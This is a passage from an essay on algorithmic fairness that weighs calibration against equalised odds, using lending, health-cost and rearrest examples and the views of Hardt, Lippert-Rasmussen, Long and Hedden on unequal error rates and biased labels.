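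The coin example also differs from the situation Hardt and colleagues had in mind, because the coins' labels contain all the information there is and nobody could predict better for room B. In lending, the spread of estimated risk among borrowers depends partly on what the lender has chosen to find out. If it knows only about long-held accounts, and these reveal less about group 1, better data could help it distinguish between that group's borrowers. A gap in error rates may therefore result from missing information that the lender could obtain, although the gap alone does not prove this.

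Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring, people do not regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias. In the loan example, the lender favours group 1 by the standard of calibration but disadvantages it by the standard of equalised odds. Among approved applicants, 92% of group 0 repay but only 80% of group 1, so the lender accepts more risk from group 1. It also refuses more of the repayers in group 1.

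Long and Hedden both allow that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. Long adds that a high false positive rate can damage a whole community, which may justify a higher threshold for detaining its members. Hedden accepts that there can be good reason to modify a fair algorithm if its use has harmful effects that nobody can prevent any other way. Their arguments are therefore compatible with auditing error rates and investigating the gaps. They are a stronger objection to the dummy method, whose penalty closes every gap regardless of its cause.

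Replacing equalised odds with calibration would not solve the problem of biased labels. The health algorithm was well calibrated for costs, and Long points out that a score calibrated for rearrest is miscalibrated for reoffending if policing is biased. With either criterion, a developer needs evidence about the true outcome from outside the records, such as the laboratory results that revealed the health algorithm's bias.
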